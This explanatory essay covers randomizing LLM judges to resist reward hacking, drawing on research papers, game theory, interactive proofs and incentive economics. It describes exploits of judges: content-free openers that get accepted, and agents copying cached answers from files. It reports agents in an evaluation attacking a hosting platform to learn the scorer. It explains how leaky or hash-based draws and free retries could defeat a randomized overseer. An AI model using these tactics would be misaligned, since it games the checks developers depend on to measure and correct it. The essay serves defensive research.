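# Randomizing an AI Overseer to Make It Harder to Exploit

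## What does it mean to randomize an overseer on purpose?

Developers of language models increasingly use one model, called a judge, to score the output of another. The judge compares an answer with a reference solution or a list of criteria and returns a number, which developers can use to rank finished systems or train new ones. A judge is one kind of overseer, a term for whatever scores or approves an AI system's outputs. Randomizing the overseer means choosing at random which judge, instructions or criteria apply to a given answer. This is meant to keep the system in training from adapting to the quirks of any one of them.

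Some of those quirks are crude. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct reference answer and, in place of a solution, a string with no content. They measured the false-positive rate, which is how often a judge accepts a given bad answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, accepted "Thought process:" in 67 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted it in 1.5 to 29 percent. GPT-4o accepted a lone colon in up to 24 percent of cases, and Anthropic's Claude 4 did so in up to 54 percent.

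Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem by accident when a training run collapsed. The first version of their paper describes how, early in the run, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments) and stayed that short. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the Qwen judge kept rewarding.

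One remedy is to retrain the judge. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences, labeled them wrong and added them to the training data for two judges. Neither judge accepted any of the ten test strings more than 5.4 percent of the time on any benchmark. This repair was possible only because someone had already noticed the openers. Randomization is meant to help with weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet.

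### How a score changes a model

The model in training is called the policy because training treats it as a rule for producing outputs with certain probabilities. At each step, the training program samples answers from the policy, gets a score for each, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The program has no other information about an answer's quality, so if the empty answer "Thought process:" earns 1 and an honest but mistaken calculation earns 0, the empty answer becomes more common in the next sample. An output that earns a high score without the quality the score should measure is an exploit, and learning to produce exploits during training is reward hacking.

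When a question has a known answer, the judge only needs to say yes or no. Medical advice and scientific explanation offer no such answer key, so developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In the version that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use, the judge marks each criterion *k* as met (*s<sub>k</sub>* = 1) or unmet (*s<sub>k</sub>* = 0), and the reward is the weighted fraction met:

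R = Σ *w<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>k</sub>*

An answer that meets criteria with weights 5 and 2 but misses one with weight 3 scores 0.7. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", are generic and recur across thousands of prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" wherever it appears, whatever the bullets contain.

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, often sixteen, and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose fifteen answers to a hard question are honest failures that score 0, and the sixteenth is just "Thought process:", which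 is accepted and scores 1. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the empty answer gets an advantage of nearly 4 while each honest attempt gets about −0.26. If every answer in the group later becomes an accepted opener like this one, the scores are all equal and every advantage is zero, so the training signal doesn't push the policy back toward honest attempts.

GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates that if a type of empty answer makes up 4 percent of the policy's output and the judge accepts it 10 percent of the time, training produces about one rewarded exploit per step, or about 300 over 300 steps. A policy had learned to exploit a judge that the researchers had engineered at about that scale. For one judge, the expected rate stayed below 0.17 per step, and the researchers did not train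 against it.

### Quality, bias and noise

A simple model of the judge's score makes it easier to see what randomization could and could not change. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as a sum of three terms:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is whatever the judge systematically rewards apart from quality, such as length, flattery or a favored format. Noise is the part of the score that varies randomly from one scoring to the next. Reward hacking means the average bias term grows over training while average true quality stays flat or falls. Unlike bias, noise that averages to zero cancels over many samples, so it gives the policy nothing to learn.

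In real training nobody can observe the terms separately, so Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, an environment that makes this possible. One judge gives a clean score. A second adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever it finds a chosen feature, such as particular words or explicit self-praise. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on eight combinations of dataset and bias, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six.

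The six cases differed in how soon the hacking began, which the authors call discoverability, and in how fast it then grew, which they call exploitability. On an instruction-following dataset, the policy began using favored words around step 116, a favored format around step 301 and self-praise around step 478. The more often a feature had accompanied good answers early in training, the sooner the policy exploited it, because rewarding good answers also reinforces the features that tend to appear in them. Growth after discovery seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the favored format 66 percent of the time, against 95 percent or more for the other features, and the format exploit spread more slowly than the others.

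A noisy judge is different from one randomized on purpose. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-4B learned to wrap its answers in headers, bold type and invented "Key context" sections. The judge was GPT-4o at temperature 0.5, so it picked its words partly by chance. On 150 held-out factual questions, the judge accepted 31.3 percent of the trained model's answers, though only 6.7 percent contained the reference answer. When Su had the judge grade the same answers five more times, the acceptance rate varied with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, and at least 95 percent of the answers received the same grade every time. The judge's randomness only added noise around a consistent bias, which the trained model had learned to exploit.

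Bias can also come from the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes cases where the training judge marks a criterion as met but stronger judges disagree from cases where the rubric omits something important. When the rubric had such a gap, even strong judges who followed it preferred the trained model, while judges working without it preferred the model from before training. Drawing a different judge for each answer does not fix a gap in a rubric that all the judges use.

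Deliberate randomization replaces one fixed bias with one that depends on which overseer is drawn from a pool. How much this can achieve therefore depends on how much the biases in the pool differ.

### What to draw, how often, and what the policy can see

A designer has several parts of the overseer to choose from, and they differ in how much of the bias they can move.

| Drawn at random | What changes between draws | What stays the same |
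|---|---|---|
| Judge model | The judge's parameters, and with them many of its learned preferences | The rubric and the instructions |
| Prompt wording | The instructions the judge reads | The judge's parameters |
| Criteria | Which items of the rubric count | How the judge reads each item |
| Order of candidates | Which of two answers the judge reads first | Everything else |
| Decoding seed | The random numbers behind the judge's choice of words | Parameters, instructions and criteria |

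The order of candidates matters only when a judge compares answers side by side, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it influences the verdict there. Prompt wording can also have a large effect. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt and left only the reference and the response, the Qwen2.5-72B judge's average false-positive rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 87.6 percent to zero. On a set of open-domain reasoning questions, the same change lowered the rate only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. Two prompts for the same model may therefore have very different weaknesses or nearly the same ones, so a designer has to measure how much they differ.

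The decoding seed is the weakest candidate for randomization. Su's five regradings suggest this, as does another test by Zhao and colleagues, in which a smaller Qwen judge reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five samples. Its average false-positive rate on the arithmetic set rose from 12.8 to 87.6 percent. Because the test changed the reasoning and the voting together, it doesn't show which caused the increase, but repeated sampling did not prevent it.

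The designer must also decide whether a draw lasts for one answer, one group of answers, one training step or one whole evaluation. This choice matters in GRPO because it compares answers within a group. If a lenient judge scores one answer and a strict judge scores another in the same group, part of the difference in their advantages is luck. Yang and colleagues drop a random part of the rubric at each step, but they avoid this problem by scoring the whole group on the same remaining criteria.

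In ordinary training, the policy sees only its scores, never the judge's prompt or which judge was chosen. Agents with access to files may see much more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports agents that listed a working directory, found cached results from earlier evaluations, and copied the expected answer word for word. Choosing the judge at random would not prevent this, because every judge in the pool would accept the copied answer.

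The software library AgentTune draws a random prompt for each call to its judge, so that a policy cannot fit one fixed prompt. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, list this "judge-prompt rotation" among the library's built-in defenses against reward hacking. In relative mode, a single call ranks all the answers together, so they share a prompt, whereas in absolute mode each answer gets its own call and its own draw. The library also stores scores by task, answer and criteria, so an identical answer to the same task under the same criteria would presumably get its first score back without a new draw.

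The paper offers no evidence that the rotation works. Its experiments, which include small training runs and a study of legal search, never compare a rotating prompt with a fixed one. Lyngkhoi and colleagues intend the judge mainly for evaluation outside training, because calling it for every sampled answer would be slow and bring little gain. The policy would therefore seldom train against the judge that the rotation is meant to protect.

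### Practices that resemble it

Accidental nondeterminism is variation in a judge's output caused by its sampling settings, as in Su's case. Developers usually try to suppress it. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses a temperature of 0.1 for this reason, and Su's replacement judge runs at temperature 0 with a five-line prompt. Su has seen no reward hacking since the switch, though it changed both the prompt and the temperature.

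Keeping an overseer secret means hiding it without changing it. In *Rubric-Grounded RL*, the judge reads a source passage and a rubric while the policy reads only the question, so the policy can't copy the passage. But the scores can still carry information about the rubric, and because the rubric is fixed, the policy gets the same hints at every step.

A scheduled rotation changes the overseer on a timetable, for instance by switching to a new judge every hundred steps. Anyone who knows the timetable can predict the next judge, and between changes the policy trains against the same judge. AgentTune's "rotation" is actually a random draw.

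Averaging runs every judge in the pool and uses the mean score. AgentTune can do this too, and one of its worked examples averages the scores from a judge of correctness and a judge of clarity. Averaging involves no chance, but it needs one judge call per member of the pool, while a random draw needs only one in total. The policy's expected score is the same under both methods, which matters a great deal for what the policy learns.

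### Three claims for the defense

One claim is that randomizing the overseer makes exploits harder to find, because the policy has to produce a bad answer when the chosen judge is one that accepts it. Suppose only one judge in a pool of four has the weakness behind the exploit above, which earned about 300 rewards in 300 steps. If each judge is equally likely to be chosen, the expected number of rewards falls to about 75, which may be too few for the policy to learn the exploit in that time.

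Exploits also earn reward less often once the policy finds them. In the same pool, the empty answer earns a quarter of what it earned before, so honest work is more likely to outscore it. But on questions the policy can almost never solve, the empty answer still earns more than an honest attempt.

The last claim is that randomizing the overseer leaves no fixed target to overfit. Yang and colleagues argue that a criterion that rewards the same things at every step is a stable target, and that training repeatedly reinforces any easy way of meeting it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic prompt optimizer that found that one judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, then wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of them. If the judge changes from draw to draw, there is no single list of keywords to learn. But the pool of judges and the odds of drawing each one may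 stay fixed for the whole run, and these are also a kind of target.

How these claims apply depends on who faces the draw. A policy in training meets thousands of draws and adapts to their average, which requires no information about the mechanism. An opponent that must commit to one answer before an unknown draw has no average to learn from, so its best move is to find out how the overseer works. Some AI agents already try to do this. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organization METR, that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the evaluation's scorer.

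## When does an unpredictable check defeat an opponent who knows how it is drawn?

Suppose an opponent knows everything about the overseer except which judge will be drawn next. It knows which judges are in the pool, which bad answers each one accepts, and how often the designer draws each of them. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to calculate how much protection remains.

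### A game with two judges

Suppose a designer has two judges, A and B, and the opponent has two exploits, *a* and *b*. Judge A accepts *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1. Judge B accepts *a* with probability 0.2 and *b* with probability 0.6. These numbers are illustrative. The opponent wants to maximize the chance of acceptance and the designer wants to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

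If the designer always uses judge A, the opponent sends *a* and succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the designer always uses judge B, the opponent sends *b* and succeeds 60 percent of the time, so B is the best fixed judge.

Now let the designer draw A with probability *q* and B otherwise. The chances of acceptance become:

exploit *a*: 0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.7*q*

exploit *b*: 0.1*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.6 − 0.5*q*

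Drawing A more often makes exploit *a* succeed more often and exploit *b* less often. Since the opponent will send whichever exploit does better, the designer should make their success rates equal, which happens at *q* = 1/3. Both exploits then succeed 43 percent of the time. Even if the designer announced these odds, the opponent couldn't succeed more often than that.

A plan that chooses among options with fixed odds is a mixed strategy, and one that always picks the same option is a pure strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies settle every two-player zero-sum game in which each side has finitely many options. Write *d* for the designer's odds over judges, *e* for the opponent's odds over exploits, and S(*d*, *e*) for the resulting chance of acceptance. His minimax theorem is:

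min<sub>*d*</sub> max<sub>*e*</sub> S(*d*, *e*) = max<sub>*e*</sub> min<sub>*d*</sub> S(*d*, *e*)

On the left, the designer commits to its odds and the opponent responds, and on the right the order is reversed. Because the two sides are equal, neither player loses by revealing its odds. The opponent can guarantee itself 0.43 by sending *a* with probability 5/12 and *b* otherwise, so no odds over these two judges can push the figure lower. With pure strategies, the order matters, because a designer who commits first concedes 0.60, while an opponent who commits first to a single exploit can count on only 0.20.

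But the odds have to be right. A fair coin concedes 0.55, and drawing A two times in three concedes 0.67, which is worse than using B alone. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that, for image classifiers, a random draw from a pool is never less robust than the pool's worst member. If all the members are about equally robust, drawing among them either helps or makes no difference. Averaging the members' raw scores has no such guarantee, because one very confident mistake can outweigh the other scores. According to the paper, this does not make averaging more vulnerable in general.

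Suppose the opponent now discovers a third exploit, *c*, which both judges accept with probability 0.8.

| Designer's choice | Exploit *a* | Exploit *b* | Exploit *c* | Conceded before *c* | Conceded after *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Fair coin | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| A one time in three | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

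The best mixture now concedes 0.80, the same as B alone. No choice of odds can do better, because *c* works equally well against either judge. Randomizing helped earlier only because the exploit that worked on one judge tended to fail on the other.

### When the options are endless

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied the same contest between an image classifier and an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. Both sides have infinitely many options, so von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply, and whether the randomized game has an equilibrium remained an open question. They proved that for any single classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better against its worst attack than the single classifier does against its own. The mixture combines the original classifier with the best response to the attack on it,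 so attacks that work well on one fail on the other. The result holds even if the attacker knows the exact odds of each classifier being used.

A small example in the paper counts the attacks that would succeed on a set of points near a classifier's boundary. The original classifier allows eight. Adversarial training, the standard remedy, moves the boundary to cover known attacks, which blocks five but opens four new ones, leaving seven. If the defender instead picks between the original and a second classifier with equal probability, two of the old attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones each work half the time. The expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5. The gain is small and has the same source as the gain in the game with two judges.

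The proof assumes that attacking has some drawback for the attacker, such as the computing time it takes or the risk of detection. In the paper's example of an attacker who faces no such drawback, the attacker shifts every image toward the boundary and the defender can do nothing to reduce the damage. The proof also assumes that the defender can build whatever second classifier it needs. A designer of an overseer more often chooses among existing language models, and perhaps none of them rejects what the first judge wrongly accepts.

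There are finitely many answers of limited length, so in principle the minimax theorem covers a pool of language-model judges. In practice, nobody can fill in the whole table. A designer who has tested the judges only on *a* and *b* will draw A one time in three and expect to concede 0.43, but that figure no longer holds once someone finds *c*, which the designer did not test.

### A random check that comes with a proof

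For some tasks, mathematicians can prove that no equivalent of *c* exists. One is checking a claim that Z is the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices (square grids of numbers), X and Y. The obvious check, multiplying X and Y again, is slow. According to *Randomness in Computing* (Raskhodnikova, 2022), the schoolbook method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps and the fastest known method takes about *n*<sup>2.37</sup>.

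The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quicker way in the 1970s. The checker picks a random list *r* of *n* zeros and ones, computes X(Y*r*) and Z*r*, and accepts the claim if they match. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, or about 3*n*<sup>2</sup> steps. For matrices 10,000 numbers wide, twenty tests take about 6 billion steps, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method.

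Lecture slides from Georgetown University present the check as a defense against an untrusted party who supplies the product. A small example shows why the list has to be random. Suppose the true product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), and a cheat claims (5, 3) and (10, 8). If the checker always used the list (1, 1), it would compare row sums, which are 8 and 18 in both versions, so the false product would pass every time. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) each compare a single column and catch the error, while (0, 0) misses it. Two of the four possible lists catch the false product, and the cheat can't know which list the checker will pick.

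To prove this in general, let D = XY − Z, the difference between the true product and the claimed one. If the claim is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. The test misses the error only if D*r* is zero in every row. Row *i* of D*r* equals D<sub>*ij*</sub>*r<sub>j</sub>* plus terms that don't depend on *r<sub>j</sub>*. Whatever those other terms add up to, at most one of the values *r<sub>j</sub>* = 0 and *r<sub>j</sub>* = 1 can make the row zero, and each value has probability one half. So each random test catches a wrong product with probability at least one half. Twenty independent tests all miss the error with probability at most 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, less than one in a million.

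Every individual list is a weak test that many wrong products would pass. The check works because no wrong product passes more than half of the lists. In terms of an overseer, there must be some fixed fraction δ, greater than zero, such that for every bad output *y*:

Pr(the drawn judge rejects *y*) ≥ δ

If the designer makes *k* independent draws and requires all of them to accept, a bad output gets through with probability at most (1 − δ)<sup>*k*</sup>. In the two-judge game, δ is 0.57 when *a* and *b* are the only exploits and falls to 0.20 when *c* is added.

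No theorem guarantees that a pool of language-model judges meets this condition. The algebra above covers every wrong matrix, including those nobody has thought of, but a designer can test judges only on bad answers that already exist. There is also evidence that the judges' errors overlap. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with human raters on whether a model's output was harmful. One judge was right 54 percent of the time overall but only 17 percent of the time on outputs that all the other judges got wrong.

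Freivalds' check also never rejects a correct product, so the checker can require twenty passes in a row. Judges sometimes reject good answers. If a judge accepts good answers 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent from one draw to the next, only 12 percent of good answers would pass all twenty draws.

### Questions the prover cannot predict

Computer scientists have studied a more general version of this situation, the interactive proof. A verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and tries to get a claim accepted. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2007) defines such a system by two requirements. If the claim is true, some prover can always convince the verifier. If it is false, the verifier must reject with probability at least one half, whatever the prover does. This second requirement is the rejection condition with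 δ at one half. Repeating the procedure *k* times cuts the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

A verifier that doesn't use random numbers gains nothing from asking questions. The prover can work out each question in advance and hand over a transcript of the whole conversation. The verifier then only has to check that it would have asked those questions and accepted those answers. Arora and Barak (2007) use this argument in *Computational Complexity* to show that such a verifier can check exactly the claims in NP, the class of problems in which every true claim has a reasonably short proof that a computer can check quickly.

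When the verifier asks random questions, the class of problems it can check grows to PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most specialists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Goldreich points out that the verifier must also tolerate some chance of error, because a randomized verifier that never accepts a false claim can again check only problems in NP.

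Comparing two graphs shows how random questions help. A graph is a network of points joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the points of one turns it into the other. Writing down the relabeling proves that two graphs are isomorphic, but nobody knows a short written proof that works for every non-isomorphic pair. An interactive proof can show that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it started from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell. If they are, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is wrong half the time.

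These results concern precise mathematical claims and rely on asking questions, which a judge that reads one finished answer does not do. They still explain what the random numbers contribute, because an opponent can fully prepare for any check it can predict.

### The answer has to come before the draw

In the graph test, a prover who could see which graph the verifier picked would answer correctly every time, whether or not the graphs differed. That test therefore depends on keeping the pick secret. But Arora and Barak present a theorem that any interactive proof can be rebuilt, with two additional rounds, so that the verifier shows the prover each coin toss as soon as it happens. The prover then knows all the past tosses but none of the future ones.

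For graphs, the rebuilt test measures the size of the set of all graphs that relabeling either of the two can produce. In the simplest case, this set is twice as large when the two graphs aren't isomorphic as when they are. The verifier announces a random condition that only a small share of graphs satisfy, and the prover has to produce a member of the set that satisfies it. Over several rounds, the prover succeeds noticeably more often if the set is large. Seeing the condition doesn't help a dishonest prover, because the two graphs determined the set before the verifier tossed any coins.

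A designer can therefore publish the draw once the opponent can no longer change its answer. Work on randomized classifiers makes the same assumption. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) defines a randomized ensemble as one that chooses its classifier independently of the input, and calls this independence crucial because it keeps an adversary from tampering with the choice.

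If the opponent sees the draw before it moves, a random overseer can do worse than a fixed one. In the game with *a* and *b*, the opponent would send *a* to judge A and *b* to judge B, and succeed with probability (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.6) = 0.70. Against judge B alone, it would succeed with probability 0.60.

The random choice of judge could leak through a file that an agent can read. It would also be predictable if a developer who wanted repeatable scores computed it from the text of the answer. The choice would look random, but an opponent who knew the formula could reword its answer until the formula picked a lenient judge.

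### What a rejected exploit costs

Lowering an exploit's chance of success is not the same as making it unprofitable. Let *p* be the chance that the overseer accepts the exploit, V the gain if it does, P the penalty if it does not, and H the payoff from honest work. An opponent who cares only about the expected payoff will use the exploit when:

*p*V − (1 − *p*)P > H

If V = 1 and H = 0.3, as for an honest worker who earns full marks on three tasks in ten, an exploit with no penalty has a higher expected payoff than honest work whenever *p* is above 0.3. In the two-judge game, randomizing cut *p* from 0.60 to 0.43, which is still too high to deter this worker from using the exploit.

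With a penalty of 0.5, the exploit earns 0.6 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.40 against judge B alone, which still beats honest work. Against the best mixture, it earns about 0.15, less than honest work earns. Neither this penalty nor the randomness would have been enough alone. Deterring the exploit takes a penalty above 0.75 with judge B alone, but only about 0.24 with the mixture.

This assumes that the overseer can tell a rejected exploit from an honest mistake. Suppose it applies the same penalty to everything it rejects, and accepts honest work with probability *h*. Then H changes from 0.3 to *h*V − (1 − *h*)P, and the inequality reduces to *p* > *h*. The penalty cancels out, so raising it doesn't make honest work more attractive than the exploit. At most, it might persuade the opponent to submit nothing. A judge that gives zero to both empty answers and honest mistakes is an example of this, with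 P equal to zero.

### Retries

Randomness can also help the opponent. Suppose each submission goes to one judge drawn at random from a pool of ten, and one of the ten accepts a certain bad answer. A single submission succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the opponent can resubmit the same answer after each rejection, the chance of success within twenty tries is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88 percent. A deterministic judge that rejected the answer once would reject it all twenty times.

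Repetition helps whichever side needs only one success. Freivalds' checker rejects a product that fails any of its twenty tests, so a cheat has almost no chance. If the cheat could instead resubmit a wrong product until it passed one test, the (5, 3) product above would almost certainly pass within twenty tries.

The 88 percent figure applies only if the acceptance rate is the rate across draws for a single answer. If a single judge accepts an exploit on one question in ten but always gives the same verdict on the same text, resubmitting a rejected answer doesn't help. The judge Su tested came close to this, since its grades hardly changed when it reread the same answers.

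Free retries can also make dishonest attempts more rewarding than honest work. At *p* = 0.1 and with no penalty, one attempt has an expected payoff of 0.1, well below the 0.3 from honest work. But an opponent who can retry without limit will eventually get the full payoff of 1. It can expect nine rejections first, so a penalty of about 0.08 for each would be enough to make honest work the better choice.

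An opponent facing a deterministic judge can still vary the answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows what may happen when an opponent makes many different attempts against the same judge. It examined attacks that try to get a language model to produce harmful content, such as instructions for a crime. One of them, Best-of-N, randomly changes the characters of a request and collects up to 10,000 responses. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge marks any one response as harmful. Even a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless response in a thousand would be expected to flag about ten out of 10,000 harmless responses.

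Human raters labeled 6,642 responses that a first judge had marked as harmful. The researchers then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that the human raters also found harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The attack generated so many candidates that the judge's mistakes accumulated, and a single mistake was enough to count as a success, even though nobody had designed the attack to fool judges.

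Another result suggests that judges may become less accurate when an attack is deliberately aimed at them. An attack called GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply, and a variant uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search. When Llama-3.1-8B responded to ordinary GCG attacks, a judge called JailJudge ranked a harmful response above a harmless one 64 percent of the time. With the variant, it did so 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison covers only one model and one judge, and it doesn't establish that using the verdicts caused the difference.

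As a remedy, the study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request before declaring success, so that one lucky mistake matters less. The equivalent for an overseer would be to require acceptance on several independent draws. Like Freivalds' repetition, this works only to the extent that the judges reject different mistakes, and it also rejects more good answers.

A designer can also make resubmitting the same answer useless by making the verdict permanent. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a way to do this for classifiers that add random noise to their input. The designer draws a set of random values once, before deployment, and the classifier always returns the majority verdict over those values, so the same input always gets the same label. For an overseer, this would mean drawing a panel of judges once and keeping it. But because the panel would never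 change, an opponent who learned which judges were on it could look for an answer that most of them accept, and could test slightly different versions until it found one.

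## Do people game a reward scheme less when its terms are drawn at random?

The opponent in a zero-sum game wants the overseer to fail, but employees, hospitals and students usually want the best reward for the least effort. Some of what they do to earn it is also what whoever sets the reward wants. Economists have asked whether people and institutions like these do more of the job when they don't know which parts will count.

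Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea that randomness reduces gaming to Jeremy Bentham. He argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study all the material if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. In 2004, Bevan and Hood made a similar case in the *British Medical Journal* about English hospitals, which were gaming a published list of performance indicators. They proposed making the assessment more random, even if that made it less transparent.

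The magazine U.S. News publishes the weights it uses to rank American law schools. Some schools have responded by cutting their full-time enrollment, which raises the median test score, and by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates. Such examples suggest that knowing the terms encourages gaming, but they don't show that random terms would prevent it. Ederer and colleagues study that question with a mathematical model, which they do not test on real people.

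### Two tasks and a worker who knows which is easier

In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks. The worker finds one of them cheaper in effort, and the employer doesn't know which. If the worker puts effort *x* into the cheaper task and *y* into the costlier one, the total cost to the worker is:

½(*x* + λ*y*)²

The number λ is at least 1 and measures how much harder the second task is. The employer benefits most from balanced work. The number δ measures how much more the employer values effort on the neglected task than on the favored one. The employer sees only a measure of performance on each task, which includes random error, and cannot see effort itself.

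If the employer pays the same known rate for both tasks and λ is above 1, the worker does only the easier one, since effort on either earns the same pay. To make both tasks worth doing, the employer would have to pay exactly λ times as much for the harder task, but the employer doesn't know which task that is.

Offering two contracts and letting the worker choose doesn't solve this. A worker who finds task 1 easier will pick the contract that pays extra for task 1, though the employer meant it for workers who find task 1 hard. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of contracts with known, fixed rates can get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

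Now let the employer toss a coin after the work is done. One task earns β per unit of performance and the other earns *k*β, where *k* is less than 1. The worker knows both rates and the odds, but not which task will get the higher rate. Working only on the easy task has become a gamble, and a worker who dislikes gambles can reduce the risk by doing some of the other task too. When *k* is zero, so that only one task pays, and the worker does some of each, the paper's solution for the difference in effort simplifies to:

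*x* − *y* = ln λ / (*r*β)

Here *r* measures the worker's risk aversion. If the second task is 10 percent costlier (λ = 1.1) and β is 1, the formulas give the following efforts.

| Aversion to risk (*r*) | Effort on the cheaper task | Effort on the costlier task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 0 (indifferent to risk) | 0.50 | 0 |

The coin is the same in every row. Once *r* falls to about 0.2, the worker abandons the costlier task altogether.

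### The protection comes from aversion to risk

A simpler example shows why. Suppose a worker has one unit of effort to divide between two equally easy tasks, and a fair coin decides which one pays. The worker values an amount of pay at its square root, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. Putting all the effort into one task gives an equal chance of earning 1 or nothing, which is worth 0.50 on average. An even split earns 0.5 for certain, which is worth 0.71, so the worker prefers the even split.

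A risk-neutral worker, who cares only about average pay, expects 0.5 from any division of effort and so has no reason to prefer one division over another. If one task becomes 10 percent more productive per unit of effort, this worker puts all their effort into it and expects 0.55. The worker with square-root utility puts only about 52 percent of their effort there.

The paper supports both halves of this example. Its main results use one particular formula for risk aversion, but an appendix extends the balancing effect to any utility function in which each extra unit of pay adds less, such as the square root. A risk-neutral worker treats the coin flip exactly like a known contract that pays both tasks equally, and puts all their effort into the easier task.

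The paper also shows that tossing a coin is useful only when the worker prefers one task and the employer can't observe which. If the employer wants balanced effort and the worker finds both tasks equally hard, a known contract with equal rates does at least as well, because the worker has no reason to neglect either task.

Even a strong aversion to risk doesn't help when each task can only succeed or fail. Ederer and colleagues point out that the coin would have no effect in an earlier model by MacDonald and Marx, which scores tasks this way. Suppose the worker earns 1 if the task the coin picks succeeded and nothing otherwise, and the two tasks succeed with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. With only two possible payments, every worker, however cautious, wants the highest chance of the larger one. That chance is (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>)/2, so raising the probability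 of success on the easy task counts exactly as much as raising it by the same amount on the hard one. Judges that only accept or reject an answer produce this kind of score.

### What the extra risk costs

A worker who dislikes risk will accept a random scheme only for higher average pay. Part of the risk comes from the coin toss that decides which task is paid, and this part shrinks as the worker balances effort between the tasks. The rest comes from errors in measuring performance. Independent errors partly cancel when both tasks count, but not when only one does. For the same total effort, paying for one task doubles the extra pay needed to cover the risk from these errors, compared with paying almost equally for both.

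Whether the balance is worth this drawback depends on the parameters. Suppose δ = 3, *r* = 4, the measurement errors are independent with a variance of 0.02, and the second task is 10 percent harder for the worker. The formulas in the paper then give the employer a payoff of 0.052 from the best contracts with known terms and about 0.077 from the best coin flip. An employer who could see which task the worker found easier would get 0.096, so the coin flip recovers more than half of what the employer loses by not knowing.

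If the second task costs twice as much, the result reverses. The best known contracts yield 0.029, while randomizing with any coin that keeps the worker on both tasks yields less than 0.01. Getting workers to balance the tasks now takes so much risk that the employer does better to let each worker specialize.

Ederer and colleagues prove that a well-designed coin beats every menu of known rates in three extreme cases, provided that the employer values balance enough:

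- the worker's preference between the tasks is very weak;
- the worker is very averse to risk and measurement errors are very small;
- measurement errors are negligible or almost perfectly correlated, so counting both tasks does little to cancel them.

In each case, the employer's payoff approaches what it would be if the employer knew the worker's preference. Contracts with known terms do better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the worker is not risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the employer's desire for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference (δ ≤ λ).

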